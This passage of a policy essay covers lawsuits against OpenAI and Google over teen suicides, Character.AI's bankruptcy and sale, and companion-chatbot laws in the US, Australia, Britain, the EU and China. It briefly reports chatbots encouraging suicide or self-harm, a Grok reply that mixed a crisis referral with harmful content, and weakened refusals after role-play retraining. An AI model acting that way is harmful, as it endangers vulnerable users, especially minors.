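The next important rulings may come from San Francisco. On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* counted 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, most of them claiming strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the shared questions before trial. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own case and has to prove what happened to its relative.

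OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and therefore exempt from strict product liability. The argument has some merit, because product law developed around objects that are the same for every buyer, while ChatGPT writes a different answer for each user, somewhat as an adviser would. But an adviser is a person with professional duties, and no such person writes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also releases the same model to a billion people, who can't inspect it. Conway's distinction between the app's design and its expression seems a sensible compromise, and Schulman could adopt something like it. If OpenAI won the point completely, the families could still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove carelessness.

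The question was still open at the start of December, and a federal judge may have to answer it for Google, too. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a product liability suit over a 13-year-old's use of Gemini on a school laptop has moved to federal court in California.

State attorneys general have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Their main claim, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states object, for example, to the company's rating of its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13 and over.

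In these suits, a state can generally show that a safety claim was misleading without proving that the claim caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. OpenAI can reply that it has published its failures as well, including low test scores and the warning about long conversations. It may also argue that a word like "safe" is too vague to mislead anyone, though that would be an awkward argument to make about a product for teenagers.

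### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In its notice to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if no buyer wanted to run it.

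Character.AI's accounts suggest that its operating costs would have made it fail even without lawsuits. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports from the chief executive's sworn declaration that revenue was $5.3 million in August 2026, against an operating loss of $8–9 million a month. From January to August, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to figures from 404 Media repeated in the news blog Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Together, these costs averaged about $9.5 million a month. August's revenue matched the company's monthly record, so even in its best month it would have lost about $4 million before any legal bills. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company accepted in its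 filings that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

But many technology companies survive years of losses because investors keep funding them, and liability seems to have made that funding harder to get here. In another sworn declaration, the company's banker said that a previous bank had approached about 28 potential partners and buyers. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the feedback that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great". The banker was reporting this secondhand, in a document meant to persuade the court to allow a short auction. Some investors may also have cited the lawsuits out of politeness when their real objection was the company's finances. Still, liability is a believable reason that nobody rescued the company, although it needed rescuing because of its running costs.

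The case is weak evidence that lawsuits make companion apps impossible to run. Chai's revenue was about twice its computing costs, while Character.AI spent more than it took in.

One of Character.AI's cost-cutting measures could have affected safety. According to the declaration, the company stopped developing its own base models and began retraining open-weight ones. Zhao and colleagues found in their experiment that retraining open-weight models for role-play weakened their refusals unless the researchers took care to prevent it. Whether Character.AI took similar care isn't public.

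### The sale

Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. It had paid $7.5 million of this before the bankruptcy, and had hired most of the staff. Disney did not offer to run the app, so its bid alone would have led to a shutdown.

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", and that Disney had won its licence for $20 million. The court will consider both results at a hearing on 7 and 8 December (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part of the bid for the app is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer is a new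 company owned by a venture fund (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

Character.AI is seeking a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally doesn't take on responsibility for the old company's lawsuits, so people with claims have to seek payment from the sale money, along with other creditors. The two bids total $44.7 million in cash, including what Disney had already paid, but the company's debts exceed $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A family with a good case might receive only part of what a jury would have awarded, unless insurance or another defendant, such as Google, covered the rest.

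The threat of damages should encourage a deployer to add safeguards, but lawsuits do less to make apps safer when the company is already running out of money. It has less to lose, and its app can remain available after the company fails.

A coalition of states has given the court its conditions for any buyer of Character.AI, including age checks that don't rely on a typed birthday, safeguards for users in crisis, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists or doctors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports the states' warning that the company's ban on open-ended chat for minors is voluntary and that a new owner could lift it at any time. The buyer has committed in a press release to maintaining the app's safety standards, but a court order would protect users much better.

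The company also says it won't transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. That is the right rule, but it depends on knowing who those users are. Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025, according to the states, so it has probably recorded many children as adults. Their chats would go to the new owner with everyone else's.

### What the rules require of an entertainment bot

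Laws written for chatbots can require safeguards before anyone is hurt. The table compares the main American rules with those in Australia, Britain and the European Union.

| Law | Bots covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Bots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users at risk to crisis services; extra protections for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
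| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Bots designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | Detect suicidal ideation and self-harm; refer to crisis services; remind users that the bot isn't human | $15,000 a day |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill, as introduced in October 2025 | All chatbots, with stricter rules for companions | Verify every user's age; bar under-18s from companions | $100,000 per violation |
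| Australia's age-restricted material codes, in force for chatbots since March 2026 | Bots that can produce sexual, violent or self-harm material | Use age checks and other measures to protect children from it | A$49.5 million |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Mainly services where users share bots or other content | Reduce illegal content, including encouragement of suicide; protect children | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
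| EU AI Act | All chatbots | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people that causes serious harm; disclose that the bot is AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices |

California's law has the most useful definition for entertainment bots because it depends on what a bot can do, so a deployer can't avoid it by calling a devoted girlfriend character a game. The law exempts video-game bots only if they stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct.

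The word "cannot" sets a strict standard. If a player can get a fantasy game's talking dragon, built on a general language model, to discuss the player's own despair, the dragon probably doesn't qualify for the exemption. The studio could filter out everything unrelated to the game, but then a child who confided in the dragon would get a reply about the game. SB 243 wouldn't require the studio to include a helpline number, though a careful studio would.

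Other entertainment bots, such as Pak'nSave's recipe bot, fall outside the law because they wouldn't count as companions. An AI teddy bear probably wouldn't qualify for the voice assistant exemption, which excludes devices that sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke an emotional response, as teddy bears are generally meant to do.

SB 243 requires the deployer of a companion chatbot to publish its protocol for responding to self-harm. From July 2027, the deployer must also report each year how many crisis referrals it made. That number will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users were in distress, because detection improved, or because the filter began flagging vampire fiction by mistake. The law's requirement to prevent harmful content matters more, because a single reply can contain both a referral and something harmful, as one of Grok's did in the Singapore tests.

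New York requires a reminder that the bot isn't human at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours. California requires break reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Most users won't chat long enough to see a three-hour reminder, and it may have little effect on those who do. New York's penalty of $15,000 a day is serious for a small company, since 30 days would cost $450,000, or about 8% of Character.AI's revenue in August. But only the state's attorney general can bring a case, whereas an injured Californian can sue directly.

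The GUARD Act would go much further. Besides banning AI companions for minors, it would make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it encourages suicide or self-harm. The recklessness standard would make it harder for a company like Glimpse AI, which left its bot unchanged after a user complained, to claim it didn't know.

### Rules outside the United States

Australia has so far obtained more information from companion apps than any other country in this comparison. Its regulator, eSafety, can legally require companies to answer its questions, which is how the public knows that Nomi wasn't directing users to sources of help. In November 2026 the Australian parliament also passed a Digital Duty of Care. The government originally proposed that online services should take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, without waiting for a complaint about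 each piece of content. That approach suits chatbots well because they write new content for every user.

Britain's online safety law may not cover an app where a person talks privately to a bot that the company made, because Parliament wrote the law mainly for social media and search engines. It does cover apps where users share characters with one another, though a conversation with the company's own bot could be just as dangerous. The government said in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the law's duties on illegal content.

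The EU's ban on manipulation could apply to companion apps that pressure users to stay, but only if a regulator shows that the technique caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A new Product Liability Directive may be more useful to families. It treats software as a product, a point OpenAI is disputing in San Francisco, and it covers medically recognised psychological damage as well as death. If the technology makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, and the company must then rebut that presumption. Member states must apply the new rules to products sold from 9 December 2026, so the rules will not cover any of the recorded deaths.

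Since 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to prevent minors from becoming over-reliant on it. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like companions that went further than any rule in the table. If a user said they intended to die, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or another emergency contact. The rule would give a person like Juliana Peralta help that her chatbot could not provide. But it would also require staff through the night, which a seven-person company doesn't have, and false alarms would expose many private conversations to strangers.

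Enforcement has mostly relied on older, general laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, and in May Pennsylvania's medical board brought an action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. These actions are slow, indirect ways to stop a bot from encouraging suicide, but they don't require a regulator to prove what caused a death.

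### The case against bans and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which published Ambrose's report, prefers relying on parents' device settings to bans or universal age checks. One argument for this approach is that it protects privacy. To keep children out, a company also has to check adults, and the records attract thieves. Hackers who breached a contractor for the chat service Discord in 2025 may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users.

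Requiring a passport to use a chatbot may also discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Someone who is ashamed of them may be willing to type them to a bot only because it doesn't know who he is, and if he has to identify himself first, he may tell nobody. Critics also point out that a ban takes a companion away from teenagers who have no one else, and that some of them will move to smaller sites with fewer safeguards.

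The GUARD Act's ban could also fail in court. The US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, but upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in 2025. A companion app can resemble a violent video game or a pornography site, depending on the character, so nobody can be confident how the court would rule.

Supporters of a ban can answer most of these objections for companion apps. A device setting protects only children whose parents turn it on, and, as the states told the bankruptcy court, a voluntary ban lasts only as long as the owner wants it to. A law also intrudes less on privacy if it applies to a few kinds of app and lets an outside service confirm that a user is over 18 without passing on a name. Some teenagers will get round the checks, but Character.AI reached children partly because it was in the App Store with a 12+ rating,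 an advantage that an obscure website doesn't have.

The case for age checks is much weaker for general assistants, which the GUARD Act would also cover. Hundreds of millions of adults use them, mostly for ordinary tasks, and the better ones do far less harm in tests than companion apps do. Requiring identification from everyone who asks ChatGPT a question does not seem justified on present evidence. An age limit for companion apps does, provided that existing young users get time and human support before they lose access.
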